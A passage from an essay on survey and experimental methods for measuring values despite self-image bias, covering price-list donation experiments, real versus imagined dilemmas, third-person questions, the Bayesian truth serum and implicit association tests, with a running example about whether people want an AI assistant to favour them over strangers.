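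To keep image concerns weak in one condition, the researchers had a randomly chosen participant hand out the payments in sealed envelopes, so that nobody, including the experimenters, could link choices to names. In the other condition, participants knew beforehand that a committee of three would see their choice projected on a wall and hear them read it aloud. The table shows how many chose the donation instead of taking the €100.

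| Condition | Single offer | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Choices not linked to identity | 59% | 48% |
| Choices observed by a committee | 63% | 72% |

The order matches the model's prediction, but the evidence is not strong. Taken separately, differences this large between the two procedures would occur by chance about 6% to 7% of the time. There is stronger evidence that being observed matters more on a price list. It raised giving by 24 points there, compared with 4 points under the single offer, a difference that is statistically significant at the 1% level.

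To check whether price lists confuse people or draw them towards the middle of the list, the researchers gave 366 other people a choice that had little to do with morality, between money and a €35 voucher for the university's shop. At a price of €10, 25% chose the voucher under the single offer and 30% on the list, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that the list itself lowered giving in the anonymous condition. The researchers didn't repeat the voucher test with a committee watching, so it provides less assurance about the comparison in that condition.

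The anonymous condition matters more for measuring values. Nobody could identify the participants, yet two procedures that were supposed to elicit equally truthful answers gave results 11 points apart, so at least one was wrong. In the model with two kinds of people, the price list is accurate when image concerns are weak enough. That would make 48% the better figure and mean that the single offer exaggerated generosity.

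That conclusion depends on there being only two kinds of people. If values are spread evenly, weak image concerns can inflate the values measured by a price list more than those measured by a single offer. When image concerns add €5 to what people would give up under a single offer, they add €8 to €10 for most people on a list of prices from €0 to €100. On the list, people can distinguish themselves from those who are only slightly less generous by turning down slightly more money. Researchers who don't know how values are distributed therefore can't tell in advance which procedure will measure them more accurately.

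The experiment also shows how hard it is to identify people who would never trade a life for money. Among participants given a price list, 26% turned down even €200 when they were anonymous, and 44% did when a committee was watching. At least some of those who refused every price in public were probably trying to impress the committee, and some who refused in private may have been protecting their self-image.

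### Real and imagined dilemmas

Psychologists have made similar comparisons with choices about hurting others. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), participants received £20 and could spend £1 for each painful electric shock they wanted to spare another person, up to 20 shocks. At the end, they could multiply whatever they had kept by up to ten. They watched the shocks on a screen, unaware that the videos were recordings and that the other person was working for the researchers.

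The 20 people who made this choice for real all kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description and imagined the choice. Only 7% of them said they would keep any money, and the average was £1.53. The researchers also described the experiment to 88 other people, and 74% expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

A second study complicates the impression that this is moralized self-presentation on a large scale. The researchers made the imaginary choice increasingly realistic. In the most realistic version, 15 people met the other participant, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They "kept" about as much money as the people who made the choice for real.

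If people in the first study had given kind answers mainly because doing so cost them nothing, these 15 people should have done the same, since they had no real money at stake either. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people who read a bare description can't imagine how tempting the money would be, and fall back on the rule that one shouldn't hurt others. The format may also have mattered. The short description asked whether people would spend the £20 or keep it, whereas the realistic versions let them decide a pound at a time, and it is easier to make 20 slightly selfish choices than a single very selfish one. With only 15 people in the group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between imaginary and real choices.

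This suggests an inexpensive way to improve the AI question without real stakes. Researchers could take people through a month of specific conflicts, describing the appointment, the pain they want treated and the stranger next in line, instead of asking whether an assistant should favour its user. Some of the 20 people in the example who wrongly say no might change their answer because they would then understand what they were giving up.

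Another experiment put mice, rather than the participant's own money, at apparent risk. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages connected to a shock machine. They said that in 20 seconds five mice would receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered shocks, though most students couldn't be sure of that. Of these students, 16% let the shock go to the five mice, compared with 34% of another 83 students who imagined the same situation.

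The students had also answered ten written trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Their answers didn't predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how much they doubted the decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the gap between real and imagined choices. People may misjudge situations they have never been in, or they may use their answers to imagined dilemmas to signal virtue, since refusing to harm anyone sounds more trustworthy than calculating how many lives to save.

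Neither explanation has much support yet. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory behind much of this research, suggests a simpler one, that real conditions may just make people more willing to act, without changing how they reason about right and wrong. A student who sees a timer counting down next to a button may feel that doing nothing is absurd. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, also point out that this experiment was not the first such comparison, and that it used mice instead of human victims.

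Later studies with human victims found more agreement between what people said and what they did. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people had to either let two others receive real electric shocks or shock a third person instead. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. When they faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain fairly, so even real choices depended on what had just happened as well as on a fixed principle. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson had 301 people decide which of other participants' $1 bonuses to destroy. Their answers to imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier helped predict their choices.

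So answers to imaginary dilemmas can give some idea of who is more willing to sacrifice one person for several, even if they misstate how many people would do it. But these three studies leave room for self-image to affect the choices, because participants had nothing to lose themselves, and Dickinson guaranteed their bonuses. Their decisions had real consequences for others, but they could give the flattering answer for free, as in a survey. Of the dilemma experiments described here, only the one by FeldmanHall and colleagues made people pay to give that answer.

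### What else a stake measures

Paying people to give up the flattering answer can also lead some of them to choose against their real preferences. In the running example, 60 out of 100 people want a partial assistant, but 20 of them say they don't. Suppose researchers pay $15 to anyone who takes the partial one. Half of the 20 may decide that their self-image isn't worth $15, but 10 of the 40 people who sincerely prefer an impartial assistant may also take the money. The researchers would then count 60 people choosing the partial assistant, which is the correct total, but 10 of them would really prefer an impartial one.

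The researchers could avoid this by offering no money and giving people the assistant they choose. Anyone who picks a flattering answer then loses whatever the assistant gives away on their behalf, which could be a clinic appointment or nothing.

The same amount of money also matters more to some people than to others. A student short of rent and a well-paid engineer may care equally about strangers, yet the student takes the $15 and the engineer doesn't, which makes the engineer look more moral. A company that used such choices to decide how its assistant should treat strangers would give extra weight to the values of people who can afford to turn money down.

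Image should matter less when the stakes are large, and Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman found that people valued the WWF campaigns less as the financial stakes grew. But large stakes are expensive, so researchers often carry out only some of the choices. In the experiment on saving a life, the researchers paid one pair of participants per session, or about one person in ten. According to the model, this has the same effect as making image ten times as important, because people always get the benefit to their image but pay for it only if chance selects them. This affects both procedures equally, so the comparison between them is still fair, but all four percentages could be higher than if every choice had counted. Experiments on whether random payment changes behaviour have had mixed results.

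The laboratory itself may make people behave better. Participants know that somebody designed the choice and is interested in the result. They are also usually told the consequences, unlike the dictators who could avoid learning how their choice affected the other person. The instructions in Bonn, for example, explained in detail what would happen to tuberculosis patients without the donation. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, use Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to illustrate the danger of basing sweeping theories on a single experimental set-up.

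Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias against other experiments. Haghani and colleagues count 39 comparisons that used a laboratory choice with some real consequences as the benchmark, and only 7 that used everyday choices researchers observed without influencing them. If people pay more for moral goods in the laboratory than in ordinary life, as Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter suspect, most comparisons understate the gap between people's answers about such goods and their everyday behavior.

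An AI developer could observe behavior closer to ordinary life by looking at which setting people leave on for months, after they have stopped thinking about being studied. But if the assistant rarely has to choose between its user and a stranger, someone could leave it on the impartial setting for years, give up almost nothing, and still think well of themselves.

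## Can a person's predictions about others reveal that person's own values?

People have less reason to flatter themselves when a question is about somebody else. Researchers can therefore ask whether most people would want their own AI assistant to put them ahead of strangers, and treat the answers as clues to what the respondents want. These third-person questions are among the few techniques aimed at self-image, because respondents don't have to admit to a selfish wish, even to themselves.

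Methods that infer people's values from their predictions about others depend on projection, the tendency to assume that other people resemble oneself. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Willing students gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than unwilling students did. Psychologists at first called this a false consensus, but Robyn Dawes argued that it can be sound reasoning, because people's own preferences are evidence about a population they belong to.

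People usually project their own preferences onto others only to a degree, though. Suppose that people who want a partial assistant guess that 60% of others want one too, and everyone else guesses 40%. If 60 people out of 100 want a partial assistant, the average guess is 52%. If only 20 did, it would still be 44%. Researchers who used the average guess to estimate the true share would find a divided public almost regardless of what people wanted.

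A variant, the social-circle question, asks about people the respondent knows. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study by Galesic and colleagues, which found that people's reports of how their social contacts intended to vote predicted elections better than their own intentions did. This may have little to do with projection, since people often know how their friends vote. Few people know whether their friends would want an assistant to grab the last clinic appointment, so on the AI question they would have to guess.

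### When people misjudge each other

Third-person questions fail when a whole group is wrong about itself, a situation social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Students, for example, often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex, so their guesses reflect a shared mistake as well as their own habits.

People may underestimate how moral others are. Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* summarizes a survey of US households in which 15.6% said that low meat prices matter more to them than the well-being of farm animals, but 67.5% said that this is true of the average American. The summary attributes the difference to social desirability bias. But people would also give these answers if they sincerely cared about animals and had a low opinion of everyone else.

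The AI example shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Suppose everyone overestimates how selfish others are, so that people who want a partial assistant guess that 80% of others want one too, and everyone else guesses 60%. If 60 people out of 100 want one and 20 of them deny it, 40% say yes to the direct question and the average guess is 72%. If only 40 people want one and nobody lies, 40% still say yes and the average guess is 68%, just four points lower.

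Robert Fisher's *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993) reports three studies that compared direct and third-person questions about consumer products. The third-person version changed the answers on matters subject to social influence but had no significant effect on neutral ones, so the format probably didn't just confuse people. Respondents may still have been expressing a low opinion of others instead of their own views, since a low opinion of others should also affect answers to moral questions more than neutral ones.

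Fisher also found that people attributed an undesirable trait to an out-group but not to their own group, and took this as support for projection. The finding seems to fit the rival explanation at least as well, because people who project should do so most readily onto people like themselves. Fisher's reading also requires assuming that a question about one's own group feels too much like a question about oneself.

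Predictions about others can also be too generous. Most people who heard about the experiment with electric shocks wrongly expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real. Researchers therefore can't correct third-person answers by assuming a fixed amount of cynicism.

In two studies with other colleagues, Bursztyn instead used predictions to check for social desirability bias. They asked some participants how many people "would say that they agree" with a policy, and others how many "would truly agree". The answers differed little, so the researchers concluded that the bias was limited in those settings.

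This test assumes that people can judge how much others misreport. In an experiment in *Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023), people earned money for guessing others' choices after seeing either real choices or hypothetical claims. They were sensibly sceptical of the claims, but their scepticism didn't match the direction or size of the actual bias. People who can't tell where others misreport would give similar figures for "would say" and "truly" even if the bias were large.

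### Do students hide how much they use AI?

Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas compared direct and third-person answers in *Underreporting of AI Use*, which Ling and Imas first circulated in 2025. They asked University of Chicago students how often they themselves used AI and how often their peers did. In the anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates, about 60% said they used AI, while 90% said the average student did. According to a University of Chicago summary, the two figures should roughly agree because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

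That reasoning would hold if students had estimated what percentage of their peers use AI. But as The Hechinger Report describes it, the 90% is the share of respondents who believed the average student uses AI. If 60 of 100 students use it, all 100 could correctly say that the average student does, so the figures would be 60% and 100% even though nobody had lied or misjudged anyone. The farm-animal survey has the same problem.

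The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey what they thought of the gap. Respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were lazy or couldn't do coursework on their own, and one thought students feared expulsion. Another suggested instead that a small group of heavy users makes everyone think most students rely on AI. These are students' theories about other students, so they show that AI use carries a stigma but not how many students lied about it.

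A survey at Middlebury College, reported in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), did ask for percentages. Its 474 respondents estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of respondents said they used it at least occasionally. The questions weren't identical, but the gap is much smaller than the one in Chicago.

The Middlebury results also suggest that projection is weak. Across groups defined by gender, race and type of high school, reported AI use ranged from 53% to 81%, while the average guess about peers' use ranged only from 63% to 69%. Groups that used AI more guessed higher, which is consistent with projection, but a researcher who knew only the guesses would badly underestimate the differences between groups.

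Students might underreport their own AI use and underestimate everyone else's by similar amounts, so a small gap between the two answers doesn't prove that they were honest. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students interviewed said they concealed their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. If many students do this, their peers will see less AI use than there is.

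The Middlebury researchers compared their results with logs of conversations with Claude and ChatGPT. Students in the survey and in the logs used AI for broadly similar tasks, which suggests that social desirability bias doesn't fully explain the survey's pattern. The logs can't show how many students falsely denied using AI. Only 25% of AI users in the survey said they used it to write essays, one of the lower figures, and it's unclear why. The rest may be reluctant to let AI write for them, or reluctant to admit that they do.

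Questions about cheating produce larger gaps. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with a list experiment as with direct questions. Many students probably hide their cheating, but if few of them cheat, careless answers to the list could also produce much of the gap.

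### Making the selfish answer sound ordinary

Forgiving wording is also meant to make an honest answer less unpleasant, but the question is still about the respondent. Researchers could begin the AI question with "Some people want their assistant to put them first, and others want it to treat everyone equally." They could also give people an excuse, such as being busy, or offer a scale from "never" to "always" on which no answer stands out.

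Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence on such wording as mixed:

- Belli and colleagues found that face-saving answer options made reports of voting modestly more accurate.
- Catania and colleagues found that supportive wording increased reports of sensitive sexual behaviour.
- Peter and Valkenburg found no overall effect on reports of using sexual media, but an increase among people who scored high on a social desirability scale.
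- Näher and Krumpal found no consistent effect on questions about voting, infidelity, driving under the influence and antidepressants.
- Kaplan and Yu found that forgiving vignettes made a subject seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers.

Only the first of these results concerns accuracy. People may have reported more sexual behaviour because they were being more honest, or because the wording led them to say what the researchers seemed to expect. Many non-voters in the London study also claimed that they had voted despite the forgiving wording.

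In a question about values, telling people that many others want a partial assistant may also change what they want, especially if they have never thought about it. More people would then say yes because the wording persuaded them.

### Scoring an answer nobody can check

Drazen Prelec, who also helped develop the theory of self-deception as self-signalling, proposed a way to use predictions about others to pay people for honesty. Under his Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, respondents answer a question themselves and estimate what percentage of others will give each answer. Their payment depends on how surprisingly common their answer turns out to be:

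score = log (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which is slightly lower than an ordinary average when predictions differ. The full scheme also pays people for accurate predictions, to give them a reason to predict carefully.

Because of projection, people expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. People who want a partial assistant think there are more people like them than others realize, and people who want an impartial one think the same about their own side.

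Suppose again that people who want a partial assistant predict 60% yes answers and everyone else predicts 40%. The table shows the scores each kind of respondent expects if they assume everyone answers honestly and know what both groups will predict. The scores use natural logarithms.

| | Wants a partial assistant | Wants an impartial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers they expect | 60% | 40% |
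| Average prediction of yes they expect | 51% | 47% |
| Score they expect for "yes" | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Score they expect for "no" | −0.16 | +0.16 |

Each person does best by telling the truth, although they disagree about which answer will win. If 60% of people say yes, "yes" earns 0.16 and "no" loses 0.16. Paying people for the most popular answer wouldn't work, because anyone who thought they were in the minority would have a reason to lie.

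Other schemes, known as peer prediction, also score answers by comparing them with other people's. Earlier versions built in assumptions about how strongly one person's opinion is related to another's. The truth serum doesn't, but Prelec's proof makes other demanding assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about the population, known as a common prior, and update them correctly based on their own opinion. The sample must also be large enough that no single person noticeably changes the totals.

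Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people meet the first condition, because respondents with the same opinion often make quite different predictions. Small samples were less of a problem in their experiments, where the scores stayed fairly stable as the number of respondents grew from ten to more than 30.

The scheme also depends on other people answering honestly. If 20 of the 60 people who want a partial assistant say no, only 40% say yes. If the predictions stay the same, "no" becomes surprisingly common and scores 0.24, while the 40 who honestly say yes lose 0.24. Flattering answers can therefore score higher than honest ones if many people give them and people underestimate how many do.

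The payments may also be too small to make people answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec paid $1.50 per point in one experiment. At that rate, a person who wants a partial assistant would expect to lose about 49 cents by denying it, and many people would give up that much to avoid calling themselves selfish.

### What happened when researchers paid for honesty

Weaver and Prelec cite a 2012 study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec as an encouraging early test. It asked academic psychologists anonymously whether they had used each of ten questionable research practices. About 36% of those invited took part, 2,155 in all. The researchers promised everyone a donation to charity, and told one group that its size would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. The table shows how many psychologists admitted to five of the practices.

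| Practice | Ordinary survey | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything they measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions tended to rise more for practices that the psychologists considered harder to defend, as one would expect if the scheme reduced shame or fear. But only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten practices. There was no record of what the psychologists had actually done.

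Using a charity may matter more than the scoring formula. A psychologist who lied to look good would, as far as they knew, be taking money from a good cause, so protecting their self-image becomes a reason to answer honestly. A small cash payment doesn't have this effect.

The psychologists also estimated how many of their colleagues had used each practice and how many of those who had would admit it. The researchers combined these guesses with the admissions and estimated that 9% had falsified data, more than five times the share who admitted it. Most of that difference comes from what psychologists believe about each other, so a low opinion of colleagues would inflate it.

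Weaver and Prelec could check some answers because they had invented a third of the names, films and scientific terms they asked people to recognize, a method called the overclaiming technique. In their first experiment, with 133 people, the ordinary group claimed to recognize 20% of the invented items, and the group paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognize 14%. When the researchers also offered ten cents for each item people said they recognized, people claimed to recognize 42% of the invented items without the truth serum and still 14% with it.

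Another of their experiments came closer to asking about values. People voted on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds the arts. In a real vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in an imaginary one. The truth serum brought the imaginary figure down to 47%. But the four versions of the vote had only 114 participants between them, so the truth serum could have missed the real figure by 20 points or more. Barrage and Lee had earlier found that it removed only part of the gap between real and imaginary votes.

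In these experiments, the researchers told people that the scoring system rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, but didn't explain the formula. People may therefore have responded to the claim that honesty pays rather than to the payments themselves.

Weaver and Prelec tested this by paying 27 people according to their scores without explaining anything or asking them to be honest. The participants saw what they had earned after each item, and claimed to recognize fewer invented items as they went along. In the last quarter of the survey, they claimed fewer than the ordinary group had. So people can learn from the payments alone, but these participants had 60 items in which to do so, and a survey about AI would probably ask about the clinic appointment only once. With repeated feedback, respondents might also learn which answer pays and give it whether or not it was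 true.

More recent evidence is less favourable. In *Does Truth Pay?*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before data collection), Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 participants sensitive questions. Some participants received an interim payment meant to increase their trust in the scheme. The researchers predicted that people in the truth serum groups would agree more with socially undesirable statements than people in the comparison group, but they agreed less, and the interim payment made no significant difference. Neville and Williams describe their study as the second registered report to challenge the truth serum, and conclude that there is serious doubt about using it to counter socially desirable answers.

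The truth serum may have made people more guarded by reminding them that somebody was judging their honesty, as randomized response seems to do. Or it may have made them more careful, since Weaver and Prelec's participants spent longer on the questionnaire under the truth serum, and careful people are less likely to agree with an unpopular statement by accident. Even then, the truth serum didn't reveal hidden attitudes on balance.

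### When the respondent believes the flattering answer

The truth serum gives people a reason to report what they believe, which doesn't help if they are wrong about themselves. In Weaver and Prelec's study, 54% of the people paid under the truth serum claimed to recognize the invented term "interjunction", presumably because they were thinking of "interjection". That was close to the share without the payments, although the payments sharply reduced claims to recognize many other invented items.

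Some of the false claims that the truth serum eliminated may have involved self-image. It reduced claims of recognition by about 8 percentage points for world leaders, language and science, but by 3 points for films and alcohol brands. Participants answered online, where they had little reason to impress anyone, and knowing about science is more flattering than knowing about alcohol brands. But Weaver and Prelec can't tell whether people stopped flattering themselves or just paid more attention, and they expect some unconscious bias to persist even with large payments.

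A respondent may wrongly believe they would give up the clinic appointment, just as someone may wrongly think they know the word "interjunction". A third-person question could still help, depending on what people project onto others. Their guesses will repeat the mistake if they project what they believe about themselves, but could reveal what their direct answers miss if they project inclinations they don't recognize as their own. Researchers could test this by asking people what kind of assistant they want, having them guess how many others want a partial one, and then giving them an assistant to set up. If people project unrecognized inclinations, then among those who said they wanted an impartial assistant, the ones who later chose the partial setting should have made higher guesses than the ones who didn't.

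## Do implicit measures reach values that people do not report?

Someone who wrongly believes they would give up the clinic appointment can't correct the mistake by trying to be more honest. Implicit measures might avoid this problem, because researchers infer an attitude from people's speed or errors on a task instead of asking about it. The method only works if people can't control their results.

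### Timing an association

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the best-known implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. People taking the test sort items by pressing one of two keys, and they do so faster when the categories that share a key go together in their minds. Most people find it easy to press one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words, but they slow down when insects share a key with pleasant words.

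An IAT for the AI question could use phrases such as "on my side" for the partial assistant and "no favourites" for the impartial one. Respondents would see one phrase or word at a time and press the correct key as fast as they could, in five steps:

| Step | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partial assistant | Impartial assistant |
| 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | Partial assistant, pleasant words | Impartial assistant, unpleasant words |
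| 4 | Impartial assistant | Partial assistant |
| 5 | Impartial assistant, pleasant words | Partial assistant, unpleasant words |

Researchers compare people's speed in steps 3 and 5. People learn the keys in the other steps. Someone who prefers the partial assistant should be faster in step 3, where it shares a key with pleasant words.

Suppose one respondent's times, in milliseconds, are 450, 630, 770 and 950 in step 3, and 520, 700, 840 and 1,020 in step 5. The averages are 700 and 770. Researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation of all the times in both steps, which is about 200 here, so that people who are slow at everything don't get extreme scores. The result is called a D score:

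D = (770 − 700) / 200 = 0.35

D can range from −2 to 2, and a positive score here indicates a preference for the partial assistant. Project Implicit, a website where the public can take IATs, used to describe scores of 0.15 and above as a weak bias, from 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong. A real test collects many more responses, often 60 for each pairing, and the full scoring method also handles errors and extreme response times.

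The affect misattribution procedure relies on people's judgements instead of their speed. Participants briefly see a picture and then an unfamiliar symbol, such as a Chinese character for people who don't read Chinese. They say whether the symbol is pleasant while trying to ignore the picture. If participants call more symbols pleasant after seeing one assistant's logo than after seeing the other's, researchers infer that the participants like the first assistant better.

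Greenwald and his co-authors first tested the IAT on 32 students, who sorted faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. They then gave 26 White students an IAT with first names more common among Black or White Americans. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 expressed no racial preference or a preference for Black people, but all but one of the 26 sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

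The students answered the questionnaire alone and put it in an unmarked envelope, so they had little reason to fear the researchers' judgement. Greenwald and colleagues therefore suggest that any distortion in the answers came more from wanting to look good to themselves than from wanting to look good to others. But they also acknowledge that familiarity could explain the IAT scores, since the students probably knew the White names better and people tend to like what is familiar.

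### How precise is one person's score?

Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated how much a person's score could vary by chance by repeatedly drawing random samples from that person's responses and recalculating the score. For an IAT on race, the 95% interval around a score of 0.35 ran from 0.02 to 0.68, so a person with that score could have almost no preference or a strong one. The IAT was still the best of the six implicit measures they compared. The share of people whose scores clearly differed from zero was 49 percentage points higher with the IAT than with the affect misattribution procedure.

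This margin covers only the noise within one sitting, and scores also change between sittings. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) found an average correlation of 0.35 between people's first and second scores on implicit measures, compared with 0.74 for self-reports. The pooled experiments tried to change people's scores, and some used tasks less reliable than the IAT, so 0.35 probably understates how stable IAT scores are when nobody intervenes.

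A standard formula shows what such a correlation means for one person:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − retest correlation)

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, a retest correlation of 0.35 gives a standard error of 0.32 and a 95% interval that extends about 0.63 on either side of the score. With a correlation of 0.74, the interval would still extend 0.40 on either side, which is more than the distance from "weak" to "moderate".

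These errors mostly cancel out in the average of a large group, so an AI developer could estimate its users' average score precisely, but interpreting it would be harder. An average of 0.35 could mean that users mildly prefer a partial assistant, or that they have strong preferences in both directions. A score of zero may not mean indifference either. If the phrases for the impartial assistant were harder to read, everyone's score would shift towards the partial one, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

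### Do the scores predict what people do?

Some researchers have adapted the IAT to measure whether people associate themselves with morality. In such a test, words like "me" share a key with moral words in one step and with immoral words in another. In *Implicit self-concept and moral action*, Perugini and Leone (2009) gave people this kind of test and asked them to rate their own moral character. In the first study, the IAT predicted whether participants honestly reported a result that had bad consequences for them, even after controlling for their self-rating. In the second, the IAT predicted an actual moral behaviour, while the self-rating predicted answers to hypothetical moral scenarios.

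One would expect this pattern if the IAT got past people's efforts to appear moral. *Implicit and explicit attitude dissociation in spontaneous deceptive behavior* (2009) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 22 of 60 people cheated for money. The cheaters had a stronger implicit preference for deception than the honest participants, although the two groups didn't differ in their stated attitudes or their answers to personality questionnaires. The finding may not be robust, though. Other researchers who tried to predict dishonesty from implicit attitudes found no association in one study and only a marginal one in a second, preregistered experiment.

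There is far more evidence on other subjects, especially prejudice. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) pooled 122 reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological reactions, compared with 0.36 for self-reports. Squaring these correlations shows that the IAT accounts for about 8% of the differences between people in these outcomes, and self-reports for about 13%. Self-reports predicted less well on socially sensitive topics, where the IAT should be most useful.

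Later reviews found that the answer depends on which studies they included. Greenwald (2015) compares two estimates for race, 0.24 and 0.15, and concludes that the second is lower mainly because it includes correlations that no theory had predicted. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 reports covering 36,071 people. Implicit measures (standardized effect 0.14) and explicit measures (0.11) each predicted some behaviour that the other did not. IAT scores correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.37 in the 13 studies with the most suitable methods, compared with 0.02 in the six with the least suitable.

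Defenders of the IAT point out that a bias too weak to predict what one manager will do could still add up across thousands of hiring decisions. That is a good reason to use the test to study biases in a society, but the test is less useful to a developer who wants to know what a particular user values. Kurdi and colleagues also found that implicit measures predicted controlled and uncontrolled behaviour about equally well. This fits poorly with the idea that these measures capture an automatic part of the mind, since they should then best predict behaviour that people don't control.

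If implicit associations cause behaviour, rather than only correlating with it, changing people's scores should change what they do. Forscher and colleagues tested this using 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many interventions changed implicit scores a little, but most had trivial effects on behaviour. In the 63 samples suitable for the analysis, they found no evidence that changes in scores led to changes in behaviour. Procedures that made people feel threatened had a noticeable effect on behaviour but almost none on the scores.

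This is a serious problem for the claim that the IAT measures a hidden cause of behaviour, but it doesn't disprove it. Noisy measures can hide a real causal link, and only about one sample in six measured behaviour. Nearly all the studies also used a single short session, which may have changed how people did the task that day without changing what they felt.

### Do people know their own scores?

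The case for implicit measures would be strongest if they detected attitudes that people couldn't find in themselves. In a 2014 study, Adam Hahn and colleagues explained the IAT to participants and asked them to predict their results on five tests about social groups, such as Black and White people or children and adults. Participants predicted their relative scores on the five tests fairly well. The correlation between a person's predictions and scores had a median of 0.65 across participants.

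Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 replications and found an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories but 0.37 online, and 0.60 among students but 0.36 among the general public. People in a typical online survey about AI might therefore have less insight than the original participants.

*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* objects that all the earlier tests used familiar social groups, so participants could have worked out their likely scores from what they knew about those groups, without noticing any reaction of their own. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, addressed part of this objection by asking 105 people in Germany to predict their scores for baked goods, such as croissants compared with bread. Tastes in baked goods vary more than attitudes to social groups,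 so knowing what most people prefer helps less. Participants still predicted their own patterns of scores, and their predictions were much more accurate than another participant's. But they may have inferred these patterns from what they usually buy, which would be self-knowledge but not direct access to an attitude.

In the same study, IAT scores were equally strong on average for baked goods and social groups, at 0.42. Participants used the whole scale to describe their preferences for baked goods, up to "a lot more positive", but rarely went beyond "slightly more positive" for social groups, even when their scores were just as strong. As a result, researchers could use the predictions to identify who had stronger preferences than others much more accurately for baked goods (a correlation of 0.39) than for social groups (0.21).

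Some of what looks like ignorance of one's own bias may therefore be reluctance to call it strong. If the same is true of the AI question, nearly everyone would give mild answers when asked how selfish they want their assistant to be. Researchers might learn more by asking each person to rank conflicts over things such as a clinic appointment, a concert ticket and a parking space by how much they want the assistant to favour them. People can rank these honestly without calling any of their wishes selfish.

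Predicting a score may also make people more candid. In the six studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that people who had predicted their IAT results were more willing to admit bias when asked directly. In the three studies that compared stated preferences with IAT scores, the two also matched more closely after people made predictions. That would be hard to explain if being asked to predict a bias had only made people feel they ought to confess one. A researcher could try something similar without a timed test, by asking people to notice their first reaction to losing the appointment before they say what they want.

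### Can people fake a score?

The respondent whose D score was 0.35 could lower it to zero by taking 70 milliseconds longer over each response in step 3, but she would have to know to slow down in that step, and many first-time test takers don't. Early studies suggested that people couldn't fake their scores. According to Forscher and colleagues, later studies showed that they can, particularly with specific instructions. In one of these, researchers told Germans to fake a score that favoured Turkish people.

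Experience with implicit tests may make faking easier. In the studies that Forscher and colleagues pooled, giving people the goal of reducing their bias lowered scores by about 1.07 standard deviations if they had already taken an implicit test and 0.23 if they hadn't. These studies also differed in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole gap. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* links faking to awareness, since people who can predict their scores have a better chance of controlling them.

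Researchers can catch some of the faking because it tends to produce errors. *The single category implicit association test* (2006) tested a version of the IAT with only one target, such as a single brand, and no longer found a significant effect of faking after excluding people who made many mistakes. Deliberate faking should also be less of a problem when people only want to protect their self-image. Someone who slows down on purpose to hide a selfish preference has already noticed it, so the fake score could fool a researcher but would do little to protect that person's self-image.

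### Is there a separate implicit attitude?

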